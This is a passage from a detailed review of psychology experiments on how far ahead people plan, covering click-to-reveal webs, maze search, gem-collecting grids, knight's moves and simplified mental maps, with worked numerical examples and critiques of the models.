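Participants departed from the optimal strategy most clearly when rewards varied equally and they could click anywhere. The second move in this web is forced, so every route through a given first place also passes through the place behind it. Clicking either one gives the same information about those routes, so both clicks are equally good under the optimal strategy. Participants strongly preferred the nearer one. In this environment, 92.4 per cent of their clicks went to a place whose predecessor they had already revealed, compared with 75.5 per cent for the optimal strategy.

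The preference hardly hurt their performance, because a strategy that only searches forwards does almost as well in this web. Callaway and colleagues suggest two reasons for it. In everyday life, people often have to think forwards from where they are to discover what they can reach. It is also easier to imagine what an action would lead to than to work out which action would lead to a given result. Adding a forward preference to all the models improved the predictions, and the optimal model was then the best in all three environments.

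The forward preference mattered even more in a fourth experiment, in which 93 participants planned road trips and typed in a city's name to see its hotel price. The optimal model again predicted best when it included this preference, but without it, breadth-first search did better because it always searches forwards. People still looked up a city out of order 7 per cent of the time, and were more likely to do so when it was more useful.

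### Do costs explain the heuristics?

Supporters of the resource-rational approach think these experiments explain why people use heuristics at all. Unlike a list of heuristics, a theory based on the effort of planning can derive from a new task which heuristic a person will use and how large a loss has to be before she prunes.

One objection is that the cost of thinking, λ, can be adjusted to fit almost any behavior. Nobody observes λ directly, so in the 2022 experiments the researchers chose the value between 0 and 4 points that best matched each participant's clicks. Someone who plans less therefore appears to have a higher λ. If any amount of planning is optimal for some value of λ, calling it optimal explains very little.

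The reply is that the same λ must predict how much a person plans, where she clicks and when she stops, including in rounds that the researchers left out of the fitting. The heuristic models had between three and nine adjustable parameters and still usually predicted worse. In the 2018 experiment, the fee per click was fixed at 1 point, and the optimal model still came first. The theory can also make wrong predictions, as the forward preference shows, but the researchers dealt with that failure by adding a parameter and suggesting that thinking out of order takes extra effort. The critics' worry applies to this kind of repair, which will remain a guess until someone measures the extra effort independently. It also applies to explanations of why people tended to stop too early in 2018. Perhaps clicking had a drawback beyond the 1-point fee, or perhaps they planned badly.

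In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) note that most earlier work assumed the cost of thinking instead of measuring it. In chess, this cost can be estimated from the games themselves, because time spent on one move is lost for later ones. They analysed over 12 million online games and used a chess program to compare the moves it chose after a very shallow search and after a search 15 moves deep. Players thought longer in positions where the deeper search improved the move more, and this effect was larger in stronger players. A simple model based on the measured cost of time reproduced the general pattern. This answers part of the objection, because the cost no longer depends on the behaviour it is supposed to explain. However, thinking time doesn't show which moves players considered, so the claims about search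 order still rest on the click task.

Another difficulty is that the optimal strategy is itself very hard to compute. The spider's web has 17 places but more than four billion possible patterns of revealed rewards. The 2018 study acknowledges that its model ignores the effort of choosing the best computation. Russek and colleagues answer that such theories require people only to behave roughly as if they weighed effort against reward, not to do so consciously. A simpler model, which judges each click as if it were the last, earned less and predicted people's behavior poorly. It is more plausible that people learn how to plan. *Have I done enough planning or should I plan more?* (2022) varied the cost of a click and the range of the rewards, and found that people gradually learned how much planning was worthwhile. If so, a person starts a new kind of task with a strategy that suits some other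 task.

### Clicking and silent thought

A click leaves its result on the screen, so participants don't have to remember what they found, as they would if they planned in their heads. Callaway, Yu and Mattar (2024) wrote in *Revealing human planning strategies with eye tracking* that making people click probably leads them to plan differently than they would in real life. Their task shows a reward only while the participant is looking at it. Eleven places are arranged in random order around a circle, so places next to each other on the screen may not be next to each other on the route, and participants must finish within 15 seconds.

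Under these conditions, the 28 students in the analysis seemed much more short-sighted than the people who clicked. They earned 75 per cent of the possible reward, while always taking the better next step would have earned 73 per cent. Future rewards influenced their choices only 57 per cent as much as immediate ones. Before their first move, they looked at each place one step away about 1.5 times on average, and at each place five steps away about 0.3 times. The order of their glances broadly resembled best-first search, but a best-first planner would have added up all the rewards along a path when deciding whether to continue. The students' decisions to continue depended on the reward at the place they had just looked at, and rewards earlier on the path made no detectable difference.

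The 2022 study defends clicking by pointing out that its first experiment reproduced earlier findings, including people's reluctance to look past large losses. People also searched forwards when the task gave them no reason to, which suggests that they were planning the way they usually do. Much everyday planning also involves looking things up, on a map or in a calendar. These are good reasons to trust the click task on the order in which people consider things, but weaker reasons to trust it on how much they consider. The two tasks differ in several ways, including the time limit, but the eye-tracking results suggest that clicking makes people look more far-sighted than they are when they have to keep a plan in their heads.

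The webs are also small, and the result of every move is certain. Waiting to see what happens therefore has no advantage, and the optimal strategy does all its planning before the first move. The main experiments required people to plan this way. In a follow-up without that rule, people mixed planning and moving in only 3.9 per cent of rounds, so the rule did not distort behaviour much. The certainty of the moves is a more serious limitation. If each move had a 90 per cent chance of going as expected, all five steps of a plan would go as expected only 59 per cent of the time, and it could be better to take a step and then think again. Callaway and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave uncertain environments to later work.

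### When to search deep and when to search wide

In a large tree, a planner who can examine only a few places must choose between comparing many first steps and following a few paths a long way. This problem hardly comes up in a web with eight routes. In *Deep imagination is a close to optimal policy for planning*, Mastrogiuseppe and Moreno-Bote (2022) worked out the best balance mathematically. In their model, the tree is infinitely deep and wide, and the planner can examine a fixed number of places, all of which she must choose before seeing any results. Each place is worth +1 with probability p and otherwise has a negative value, set so that the average is zero. After seeing the results, she takes the path with the highest total.

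Suppose p is one half, so that a bad place is worth −1, and she can examine six places. If she examines six different first steps, she will almost certainly find a good one, and her expected total is 0.97. If she instead examines two first steps and two continuations of each, her expected total is 1.19. The deeper search does better because rewards add up along a path, so a longer path can be worth more. But she still needs paths to choose between, because if she examines a single path six steps long and has to follow it, her expected total is zero.

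When p was one half, examining two branches at every step was best regardless of how many places the planner could examine. When the number of branches could change along the way, planners with a large budget did best by choosing two first steps and following each a long way without branching again. Wide search was better when good places were rare and the budget was small, although the exact choice made little difference in that case.

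The assumption that the planner gets no feedback suits decisions such as funding several research projects at once, but not the click task, where each result can guide the next click. Mastrogiuseppe and Moreno-Bote expect deep search, with somewhat more breadth, to remain close to optimal when there is feedback, but they have not shown this. They also assume that rewards are equally variable at every depth. In the second click experiment, large rewards could lie only at the first step, which made breadth-first search the efficient order.

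Discounting also changes which search strategy is best. With a discount factor above 0.9, deep search remained the best policy. With a factor near 0.5, rewards more than about two steps away hardly count, and the planner should search widely among the nearest options. A person who cares little about future rewards therefore has good reason not to look far ahead, even if thinking is easy for her. An observer who could watch every step of her planning would still have to find out whether she stopped early because looking further took too much effort or because she cared little about later rewards.

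## Mazes and grids: how far ahead people look

In the click-to-reveal task, participants waited three seconds for each piece of information. Someone searching a building instead has to walk to a room to see what is in it. Kryven, Yu and colleagues (2024) turned this kind of search into a game, the Maze Search Task, in *Approximate planning in spatial search*. They wanted to find out whether people plan a whole search or only pick the next place to look.

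The participant sees a maze from above. The walls and corridors are visible, but some tiles are black, and the exit is equally likely to be under any of them. The black tiles form rooms, and she uncovers a whole room at once when she reaches a place with a clear view into it. She has to reach the exit in as few steps as possible, so the order in which she searches the rooms matters. A nearby room takes few steps to check, while a large one is more likely to contain the exit.

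### Planners with and without a future

An optimal planner works out the expected number of steps for each room she could search next:

C(room) = s + p · e + (1 − p) · [smallest C(next room)]

Here s is the number of steps to the room, p is the chance that the exit is there, and e is the average number of further steps to the exit if it is. The last term covers the case where she finds nothing and has to go on. This is Bellman's recursion again, but it minimises steps instead of maximising points.

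The one-step heuristics leave out the last term. One is to always go to the nearest room, another is to go to the largest, and a third is to weigh distance against size. An intermediate planner multiplies the last term by a discount factor γ, applied once per room. If γ is 1, the planner is optimal, and if γ is 0, it ignores everything after the next room. Kryven and colleagues call this a limited horizon, but it is discounting, by the same approximation as in the six-state task.

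One maze in the first experiment shows what the discount does. It has two rooms, each five steps from the start and each with six black tiles. In the compact room, the exit is at most two steps away once she has opened the room. In the long room, it may be six steps away. Suppose the average is 1.5 steps in the compact room and 3.5 in the long one, and that walking from one room to the other takes 10 steps. Both orders then have the same expected length:

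- Compact room first: 5 + ½ × 1.5 + ½ × (10 + 3.5) = 12.5
- Long room first: 5 + ½ × 3.5 + ½ × (10 + 1.5) = 12.5

The optimal planner ranks the rooms equally, and so do the heuristics, because the rooms are equally large and equally near. With a γ of 0.5, the last term in each sum halves. The totals become about 9.1 and 9.6, and the compact room ranks first. Participants saw this maze twice, once rotated, and 71 and 68 per cent searched the compact room first.

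Kryven and colleagues conclude that only discounting explains this choice, which is true among the models they compared. But starting with the compact room also makes the outcome more variable. In the example, the search takes an average of 6.5 or 18.5 steps, depending on which room holds the exit, compared with 8.5 or 16.5 for the other order. Someone who prefers risk would make the same choice without discounting. An observer who assumed optimal planning would need another explanation, perhaps that the person thought the exit was more likely to be in the compact room.

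### Two experiments in the maze

The first experiment had 116 people and 40 mazes, most of which had only two rooms. In the two-room mazes, the larger room was usually farther away but at least as good a first choice. The researchers fitted each model to four-fifths of a person's decisions and tested it on the rest. The discounting planner's total log-likelihood was 764 higher than the optimal planner's but only 47 higher than the best heuristic's, a small lead over roughly 6,000 decisions. Two-room mazes leave little to plan, so a heuristic can do well in them.

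The second experiment therefore used 23 mazes with 4 to 10 rooms. At the start of each maze, every direction led to a room of the same size at the same distance. The directions differed only in what lay beyond those rooms, so a heuristic gave no reason to prefer any of them. Among the 100 participants in the analysis, planning models now had a much clearer advantage, leading the best heuristic by 262, so people were evidently looking past the next room.

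Decision times provide separate evidence, because the researchers did not use them to fit the models. People with a higher γ took longer before their first move and less time over later ones, as expected if they planned more of the route in advance. The first move took about half a second longer with full foresight than with none. However, the regression uses more than 2,300 first moves from only 100 people, each with a single fitted γ, so the evidence is weaker than the number of moves suggests.

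In an earlier workshop paper, *Adventures of human planners in Maze Search Task*, Kryven, Yu and colleagues tested 119 participants on 40 mazes and found that no model fit everyone. A planner with both discounting and distorted probabilities best described 25 per cent of people, and the heuristic that weighs distance against size best described about a fifth. Participants took 459 steps on average to finish all the mazes, compared with 414 for the optimal planner and 437 for always opening the largest room, so most people would have done better with that simple rule. About half said they went to the closest room first.

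The typical discount was mild, with a median γ of 0.88 in that analysis. At that rate, a cost three rooms later keeps 68 per cent of its weight. A person with this γ would still give considerable weight to costs beyond the fourth step, whereas the woman in the first maze saw nothing past that point.

### Misjudged chances and miscounted tiles

People may also search badly because they misjudge the quantities in front of them. In choices between gambles, they tend to treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. Kryven and colleagues built this into a planner with the formula

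perceived p = exp(−|ln p|^w)

where a w of 1 leaves probabilities as they are and a smaller w pulls them towards the middle. In the large mazes of the second experiment, the average w was 0.35. At that value, a chance of 10 per cent counts as about 26 per cent, and a chance of 90 per cent as about 63.

A planner with distorted probabilities can look short-sighted. If a room has a 10 per cent chance of containing the exit, the search has a 90 per cent chance of continuing. A planner that treats this chance as 63 per cent gives the rest of the search 30 per cent less weight, just as a discount factor of 0.7 would. This helps explain why the experiments could not separate the two accounts. In the second experiment, the planner whose predictions correlated best with people's first choices had distorted probabilities and no discount factor.

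In other models, people estimate the number of tiles at a glance instead of counting them, which affects both the distances and the chances in the formula. In the first experiment, a planner that combined this estimation with a discount factor had the highest correlation with people's first choices, 0.81 compared with 0.49 for the optimal planner. Kryven and colleagues conclude that people plan with a limited horizon, but they do not rule out errors about number or probability, and they do not single out a best model. The evidence against optimal planning and one-step rules is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular kind of short-sightedness.

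### Collecting gems without getting stuck

*Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues, 2025) directly counts how many steps ahead people look, using puzzles that require a definite amount of foresight. On a phone, the participant draws a path with her finger from a home square through every gem in a grid. She sees the whole grid, cannot pass through the same place twice, and has 60 seconds. She earns more points the faster she finishes. If she gets stuck, she can backtrack, which takes time.

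A grid with three gems is enough to show how going to the nearest gem can fail:

| Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Home | Gem A | Gem C |
| Empty square | Gem B | No square |

Neighbouring squares are connected. From home, gem A is one step away and gem B is two. A player who always goes to the nearest gem moves to A, where B and C are equally close. C is a dead end, and from B she can reach C only through A, which she has already used, so she gets stuck with two gems whichever she picks. The solution is to go down to the empty square, across to B, up to A and right to C.

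Eluchans and colleagues wrote eight planners that look 1 to 8 gems ahead. Each one finds the shortest path that collects that many gems, follows it, and plans again from there. If several paths are equally short, it picks one at random, and it never backtracks. In the example, looking two gems ahead doesn't help, because the shortest path to two gems still starts with A. Only a planner that looks three gems ahead finds the solution. The researchers defined a problem's required depth as the smallest depth at which a planner could solve it, so the required depth here is 3.

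Their 90 problems had 4 to 8 gems and required depths from 1 to 8. Of the 160 people who signed up, the analysis included the 65 who attempted at least 80 problems. The researchers acknowledge that these participants were probably more skilled or more persistent than the others.

The problems came in three classes by required depth (1, 2 to 4, and 5 to 8), and each step up in class cut the odds of solving a problem in time by more than half. Larger grids with more gems were also harder. But the fitted regression implies that a typical participant in the analysis solved well over 90% of the hardest problems.

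To estimate planning depth, Eluchans and colleagues counted how many gems people collected before they first backtracked, and compared this with 500 runs of each planner. In every group of problems, the planner with the required depth was most often the best match. For example, people most often resembled the one-gem planner on problems that required looking one gem ahead, and the five-gem planner on problems that required looking five ahead. A planner that always used the required depth also described people better than any planner with a fixed depth.

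### Did the classification produce the match?

The researchers used the same planners to classify the problems and to estimate how people planned, so the method partly determines the result. In the three-gem grid, the one-gem and two-gem planners never collect every gem without backtracking, so the researchers would estimate a depth of three or more for anyone who does, however they found the route. People who perform well will therefore seem to plan at least as deeply as the problem requires.

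This doesn't explain why the required depth also beat greater depths, but mistakes might. A planner that takes all the gems into account always solves the puzzle. A planner with just the required depth may succeed in some runs and fail in others, depending on how it breaks ties. People also get stuck sometimes, so the shallower planner can resemble them more closely even if they tried to plan the whole route and made a mistake.

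Eluchans and colleagues found that planners described people better when they made occasional random moves. The best-fitting depth was still most often the depth the problem required. But across all 90 problems, the noisy planner that adapted its depth did not differ detectably in fit from a noisy planner with a fixed depth of 8, which takes in every gem on the board. The results are evidence against the idea that these people always looked only a few gems ahead. They don't show whether people look as far as necessary or attempt a complete plan every time and make mistakes.

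People could also solve some of the puzzles without searching far ahead. In the example, C has a single entrance, through A, so A and C have to come last and B first. Someone who notices this has worked backwards from the end. In 44 of the problems, a gem in or near a dead end showed where the route had to end. Planners given this last gem described people almost as well as the original planners did, and adaptive depth had the same advantage.

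Participants also preferred squares with many well-connected neighbours, even when those squares were not on the shortest path. This may have helped them avoid dead ends they hadn't foreseen. It also means that, unlike all the main planners, they were not looking for the shortest path.

A measure of planning depth that doesn't depend on people's moves would help. *Gaze dynamics prior to navigation support hierarchical planning* (2026) compares where people look before they start moving with the shortest paths through one, two, three or four goals, and takes the number of goals in the closest match as their planning depth. On simple maps, with few forks, no depth stood out. Estimates from eye movements can also be wrong, but a successful route doesn't automatically raise them.

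### Looking further or re-planning more often

Time pressure reduces how far ahead people look. In the scrolling lattice task from *Prospective Optimization with Limited Resources* (Snider, Lee and colleagues, 2015), participants touched one disk in each row, choosing each time between the two disks just above the last one. Larger disks were worth more, from 1 to 81 points. Suppose the first row offers 16 points on the left and 64 on the right. A player who looks one row ahead goes right, finds at most 16 points in the next row, and ends up with 80. A player who looks two rows ahead sees 81 points above the smaller disk and goes left, for a total of 97.

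The researchers described each participant by how many rows she looked ahead and how many touches she made before planning again. Frequent re-planning is useful because the screen keeps revealing new rows. When the lattice moved slowly, people scored like a planner that looked four rows ahead and re-planned after every touch, or one that looked five rows ahead and re-planned only every few touches. When it moved three times as fast, the matching planners looked two and three rows ahead, respectively.

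People's scores can't show which of these combinations they used, but the combinations have something in common. Checking every path d rows ahead, with a new plan after every r touches, takes about

(d + 1) · 2^d / r

operations per touch. Looking two rows ahead and re-planning every time takes 3 × 4 = 12. Looking three rows ahead and re-planning every third touch takes 4 × 8 / 3, or about 11. Snider and colleagues found that a constant workload of about 12 operations fitted the fast condition well, and one of about 48 the slow condition. On this account, what stays constant at a given speed is the amount of calculation. The depth depends on how a person spends it.

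Within the rows they considered, people seemed to take every disk into account. They did not simply head for the largest disks or avoid branches with small ones, so the researchers found no sign of pruning. This is consistent with people's tendency to stop looking after a large loss in the six-state task, because here every disk was worth something and people lost points only by missing one. They could also see each disk's value from its size, so they did not have to remember it.

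The study had only six participants, two of whom were its authors, and all practised for a full session first. The depth estimates also depended on the method. When the researchers used only moves that matched a single planning depth, the averages were 3.3 rows at the slow speed and 2.8 at the fast one, a smaller difference than the scores suggested.

### Planning with unfamiliar keys

Newcomers to a game often have to learn what the controls do while they plan. In *Learning to Move and Plan like the Knight*, Velázquez-Vargas and Taylor (2025) had students move a cartoon frog across a grid to a clover. The frog jumped like a knight in chess, two squares in one direction and one to the side. Eight keys produced the eight possible jumps, but nobody told the students which key did what.

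Short-sighted planning works badly with knight's moves. Suppose the clover is one square up and one to the right of the frog. The frog can reach it in two jumps, by going two right and one down, then one left and two up, but the first jump takes it farther from the clover. A planner that looks only one jump ahead would instead jump to a square next to the clover, and from there the frog needs three more jumps.

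In the second experiment, 25 students each played 500 rounds in which the clover was one to four jumps away, with a ten-second limit. In some rounds, the frog froze and the students had to enter the jumps without seeing where they led. The researchers fitted models that combined learning the keys, a habit of repeating earlier key presses, and a search of one to four jumps ahead. The model that searched three jumps ahead had a 60 per cent probability of best describing a randomly chosen student, compared with 20 per cent for two jumps and 18 per cent for four.

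The students' scores fell as the distance increased from one to three jumps, but not detectably between three and four. In the frozen rounds, they also thought longer before the first key press as the distance rose to three, but the trend was no longer clear once four-jump rounds were included. Both results fit a search that ends at three jumps. However, in the frozen rounds that students solved in the fewest possible jumps, thinking time increased with distance up to four, so some students apparently planned four jumps ahead at least some of the time. The experiment could not have detected deeper planning, because no clover was more than four jumps away and the researchers fitted no model with a greater depth.

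Velázquez-Vargas and Taylor suggest that working memory limits how far ahead students planned, because they had to keep both the keys and the plan in mind. Their first experiment gives this some support. Students who had practised the keys on clovers one jump away later paused longer before starting on clovers three jumps away, and earned more for the same number of key presses, than students who had faced the harder task from the beginning. But the researchers did not measure working memory, and the winning model captured only about 40 per cent of the variation it could have explained.

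### A fixed limit or an adjustable one

The depths in these experiments are hard to compare, because each counts something different.

| Task | What one unit of depth means | Estimated depth | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gem grids | One gem | 1 to 8, in line with the problem | 60 seconds per grid |
| Scrolling disks, judged by score | One row | 2 to 3 when fast, 4 to 5 when slow | Depends on scrolling speed |
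| Knight's moves | One jump | Most probably 3 | 10 seconds per target |

A student who looks three jumps ahead may be doing more work than a player who looks five rows ahead, because three jumps with eight keys can produce 512 sequences, while five rows of disks contain 32 paths. A person may also think of reaching the next gem as a single step, even when it means crossing several squares.

People had good reason to adjust how far ahead they planned in the gem grids, because they could see the whole problem, knew how to move, and got stuck if they planned too little. The knight task was more likely to produce a low and apparently constant limit, since its players were still learning the controls and had ten seconds. The studies also analysed planning differently. Velázquez-Vargas and Taylor gave each student one depth for all distances, and Kryven and colleagues gave each person one discount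 factor for all mazes, so neither model allows for a person looking further ahead when a problem requires it. Eluchans and colleagues let the depth vary between problems, but pooled all their participants on each one, so their result doesn't show that any individual adjusted.

Snider and colleagues have the most direct evidence that people adjust how far they look, because the same participants looked less far ahead when the disks moved faster. However, they tested very few people. *Environmental stochasticity reduces human planning effort* (2026) also found that people planned less when chance played a larger part. It considers the possibility that people limit their search by ignoring low values or attending to only a few of the best places, rather than by stopping at a certain depth. The experiments make it unlikely that people always look a fixed number of steps ahead. People probably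 adjust how far they look, up to a limit that depends on the time they have and how much they must keep in mind. Resource-rational theory predicts such adjustment, but none of these experiments shows that people choose the best depth for the effort.

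## Mazes with obstacles: planning on a simplified map

A person can leave some obstacles out of her mental map of a maze and then plan the whole route, instead of looking only a few steps ahead. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2022), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, call this simplified version of a task a construal and try to predict what people include in it. In their mazes, a construal is the set of obstacles a person keeps in mind while planning, and she treats all the others as open floor. A maze with seven obstacles has 2^7, or 128, possible construals, from an empty map to a complete one.

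### Which obstacles to keep

A good construal is small and still leads to a good plan. Ho and colleagues score each one by its value of representation:

value of representation = (value of the plan in the real maze) − (number of obstacles kept in mind)

The plan is the best one for the simplified maze, but its value depends on how well it works in the real maze, with all the obstacles. She loses one point for each step until she reaches the goal. She also loses a point for each obstacle she keeps in mind, much as each click carried a penalty in the click-to-reveal task.

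Suppose a person's goal is four steps to the right of her start, and obstacle A fills the square halfway between them. She can go around A to the north or south in six steps. Obstacle B is in a far corner. If she keeps neither obstacle in mind, she plans to walk straight ahead and runs into A. Her plan still has her move right from the square before A, so she pushes against A forever. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Ho and colleagues use, losing a point at every step forever adds up to −100.

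The table gives the approximate value of representation for each construal, first with B in its corner and then with B moved to block the way north.

| Obstacles kept in mind | B in a far corner | B closing the way north |
|---|---|---|
| None | −100 | −100 |
| A | −6 − 1 = −7 | −53 − 1 = −54 |
| B | −100 − 1 = −101 | −100 − 1 = −101 |
| A and B | −6 − 2 = −8 | −6 − 2 = −8 |

When B is in its corner, she should keep A on her map and leave B off, because including B lowers her score by a point and never changes her route. When B blocks the way north, she should keep both. If only A is on her map, the routes north and south look equally good, so half the time she goes north and gets stuck. Her average score is then −53, halfway between −6 for going south and −100 for getting stuck. She needs B on her map to choose the southern route reliably, even though that route never touches B.

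Ho and colleagues make the probability of each construal proportional to exp(value of representation / 0.1), so better construals are more likely but people don't always pick the best one. This is the Boltzmann formula applied to maps instead of moves. The chance that she has B in mind is about 1 in 22,000 when B is in its corner, but she is practically certain to have it in mind when it closes the way north.

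The example relies on the harsh assumption that she never notices she has stopped moving. If she noticed the bump and walked round A from there, she would need seven steps, counting the bump. Ignoring A would then add one step, which equals the penalty for keeping A in mind.

### Nine measures of what people had in mind

In the first experiment, 161 people steered a dot through 12 mazes, each with seven obstacles. After each maze, they saw the maze again with one obstacle highlighted and rated how aware of that obstacle they had been at any point. In a second version, the obstacles disappeared after the first step, so people had to plan the whole route in advance.

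Ho and colleagues then designed four "critical" mazes, with obstacles that matter to the plan but lie far from the best path, like B when it closes the way north. Afterwards, half of the participants saw two obstacles, chose which one they thought had been in the maze, and rated their confidence. The other half gave awareness ratings. In the last version, the obstacles were invisible until participants hovered over them with the mouse, which they could do only before their first move.

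| Measure | Mazes | People | Differences between obstacles that the model explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | First set | 161 | 53% |
| Awareness, planning in advance | First set | 162 | 44% |
| Correct recall | Critical | 78 | 87% |
| Confidence in recall | Critical | 78 | 81% |
| Awareness | Critical | 78 | 74% |
| Whether people hovered | First set | 167 | 42% |
| How long they hovered | First set | 167 | 30% |
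| Whether people hovered | Critical | 179 | 61% |
| How long they hovered | Critical | 179 | 48% |

The percentages come from a version of the model in which people can revise their construal as they plan. Ho and colleagues chose its noise settings separately for each measure to get the best fit, so the percentages make the model look somewhat better than it is. But they had preregistered the basic model's predictions, with its settings fixed, and that model also predicted all nine measures.

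Recall is the most convincing of the memory measures because it doesn't ask people to judge their own past awareness. When the basic model's probability for an obstacle was one standard deviation higher, the odds of recalling it correctly were about 1.9 times as high. But people might have remembered an obstacle only because it caught their eye or they had walked past it. To check this, the researchers showed the same mazes to new participants who had no route to plan. Some watched for a red dot while a maze stayed on the screen for as long as an earlier participant had looked at it before moving. Others followed a trail of crumbs along an earlier participant's path. Both groups then answered the same questions.

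Adjusting for these answers hardly changed the result for recall in the critical mazes, where the odds were still about 1.8 times as high. The effect on awareness ratings fell to roughly a third of its earlier size, and the effect on confidence fell almost as much. Looking and walking may therefore explain much of people's reported awareness, but they explain little of their recall.

People might instead search the complete maze without simplifying it, trying one sequence of moves after another, and remember the obstacles that got in the way. Their patchy memory would then be a by-product of the search. This alternative is harder to exclude. To test it, Ho and colleagues ran two standard search programs on each maze and counted how often each obstacle blocked the search. They entered these counts into a regression with eight other predictors, such as each obstacle's distance from the goal.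 The construal model still improved the predictions for all nine measures, and removing it worsened the predictions the most or second most of any predictor.

The model assumes a person can keep or drop each obstacle separately, but attention may not work like that. In *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, Castanheira et al. analysed three maze experiments, two using existing data, and found that people's awareness of an obstacle also depended on the obstacles around it. This effect was stronger in some people than in others. A person may therefore have a useless obstacle in mind because it is next to a useful one.

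### Adding obstacles when they get in the way

The value of representation determines which construal is best but doesn't explain how anyone could find it. Ho and colleagues computed a plan for every possible construal and tested each plan in the real maze. They say they don't mean this to describe what happens in people's heads. In *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026) point out that the procedure defeats its own purpose. Scoring a construal requires the complete maze, so a person who did this would work harder than one who kept every obstacle in mind and planned once.

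In their just-in-time model, a person builds the map while she plans:

1. She starts with a map that has only her position, the goal and the wall in the centre of the maze, which is the same every time.
2. She plans a path to the goal on this map, preferring straight lines.
3. She imagines the next step and looks at that square on the screen.
4. If an obstacle is there, she adds it to her map and plans a new path from where she is in her imagination.
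5. She may forget obstacles that she added earlier and no longer needs.
6. She repeats steps 3 to 5 until she reaches the goal in her imagination.

The planning in step 2 is partly random, so the researchers run the model many times. They use the share of runs that end with a given obstacle on the map as the model's prediction of how well people will remember that obstacle.

In the small maze with B closing the way north, she first imagines walking straight ahead. A blocks her second step, so she adds it to her map and plans again. The two ways around A are equally long. If she goes south, she reaches the goal without adding B. If she goes north, she runs into B, adds it and turns back. B is therefore on her map in about half of the runs, whereas Ho and colleagues' model includes it almost every time.

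She never compares construals, because her map is whatever obstacles she has collected by the end. She plans once at the start and again only after discovering an obstacle, so in a maze with seven obstacles she makes at most eight plans if she forgets nothing, while scoring every construal takes 128 plans. The method works only if the maze stays visible, or if she can at least inspect it square by square. It is close to the by-product explanation that Ho and colleagues tested, since memory again reflects which obstacles got in the way. But their search programs worked on the complete maze, while the just-in-time planner searches a map that starts almost empty.

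Chen and colleagues fitted both models to the nine measures, and their own model correlated better with people's responses on every one. The difference was tiny for recall (0.95 against 0.93), and the two models made nearly the same predictions. It was much larger for whether people hovered over an obstacle, at 0.88 against 0.65 in the first set of mazes and 0.95 against 0.74 in the critical ones.

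However, the hovering task may favour the just-in-time model. Participants could not see an obstacle until they moved the mouse over it, so they had to discover obstacles one at a time, as the model does, and could not choose a construal in advance. When people saw the whole maze before they moved, the recall results hardly distinguished the two accounts.

A clearer test comes from a different task, in which 50 people predicted which of five buckets a ball would fall into after bouncing through a set of obstacles. The ball was certain to hit some obstacles, but they made no difference to the bucket. It had only an even chance of hitting others, but hitting them would change the bucket. If people keep only what affects the outcome, as the construal model assumes, they should remember the obstacles that could change the bucket better. The just-in-time model, in which people add obstacles as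 the imagined ball meets them, predicts better memory for the ones the ball always hits, and this is what the experiment found. The just-in-time model's predictions had a correlation of 0.84 with recall, compared with −0.65 for the construal model, using settings that the researchers had fixed in an earlier experiment. This is strong evidence about how people imagine a falling ball, but the participants had no route to plan. A maze experiment built on the same contrast would be a better test of planning.

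Chen and colleagues also compared the effort each method takes, using 40 random mazes and no human participants. The just-in-time planner kept fewer obstacles in memory on average, and for most combinations of penalties on searching and memory, it best balanced a short route, little searching and a small map. Planning on the full map did best when the penalty was high for searching and low for memory, presumably because the just-in-time planner has to start again whenever it meets an obstacle. Choosing the best construal was the top method only when there was no penalty for searching and a low one for memory.

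### Reusing a plan in similar rooms

Buildings often contain repeated parts, which allows another kind of simplification. Someone who has worked out how to search one hotel room can search the next in the same way. *Cognitive maps are generative programs* (2025) tested whether people do this, with 30 participants and 20 layouts of the Maze Search Task. Each layout contained several copies of the same fragment, sometimes rotated or mirrored.

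In the study's model, a language model first writes a short program that rebuilds the layout from repeated fragments, and the researchers score the program by how short it is and how closely its output matches the real layout. A planner then works out the best way to search one fragment and uses that plan in every copy, going to the nearest unsearched copy each time. If a layout has four copies with three places to check in each, there are 12 factorial, or about 479 million, possible orders for the whole search but only six within one fragment. The planner finishes each fragment before it leaves, even if it could check the last corner with less travel on the way back, so its plans are the best possible inside each fragment but not for the layout as a whole.

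Most people searched in this modular way. When the models disagreed about the next move, the modular planner predicted people's choices better than either an optimal planner or a planner with a limited horizon, represented by a discount factor of 0.7. The researchers had chosen layouts where those two planners would rarely take a modular route, so that a modular search would help distinguish the models.

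But the comparison left out simple rules such as going to the nearest room, which had described many people in earlier versions of the task. Such a rule could produce many of the same routes as modular search, because the study counts a search as modular if the person always moves on to the closest remaining fragment. The study found no clear sign that people search this way to save effort. In pilot tests, people who scored lower on a short test of reflective thinking were more modular, but the main experiment did not confirm the link.

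### A good plan for the wrong map

In an example from Ho and colleagues, someone plans to pull a coffee table across the living room but forgets about the couch. Her plan is faultless for the room as she pictures it, but she backs into the couch and stumbles.

Her mistake is different from looking too few steps ahead. Suppose a wall closes a corridor six steps from the entrance. A woman who looks four steps ahead will take the wall into account after two steps, while she still has room to turn. A woman who has left the wall off her map can trace the corridor to its end and still expect to get through when she is standing in front of the wall. More time to think helps only the first woman, because every plan the second considers treats the wall as open floor. The second woman needs someone to point out the wall, or she needs to check her plan against what she can see, as the just-in-time planner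 does.

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to simulated drivers who tend to overlook ice. Reaching the goal earns 100 points, hitting a parked car loses 100 and ends the drive, and a car on ice slips to one side with probability 0.4. Suppose the shortest route crosses a patch of ice with parked cars on both sides. Leaving aside the small penalty for each move, a driver who overlooks the ice expects 100 points, but she crashes four times in ten and averages 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20. She has already planned every move to the goal, so planning further ahead would not change her route.

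A discount factor does not reproduce this behaviour well either. Banerjee and colleagues took 100 drives by a simulated driver who tended to ignore ice and fitted a standard model that assumes the driver takes everything into account. They fitted the model's noise, its discount factor and even a bonus for driving on ice. The simulated driver had crossed two patches of ice about equally often, but the fitted model crossed mainly the first, drove more erratically and sometimes failed to reach the goal. The researchers had looked for a scenario where the standard model would fail, and no human drivers took part, so the result shows that such failures are possible but not how common they are.

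## New board games: one-step play at first, deeper search with practice

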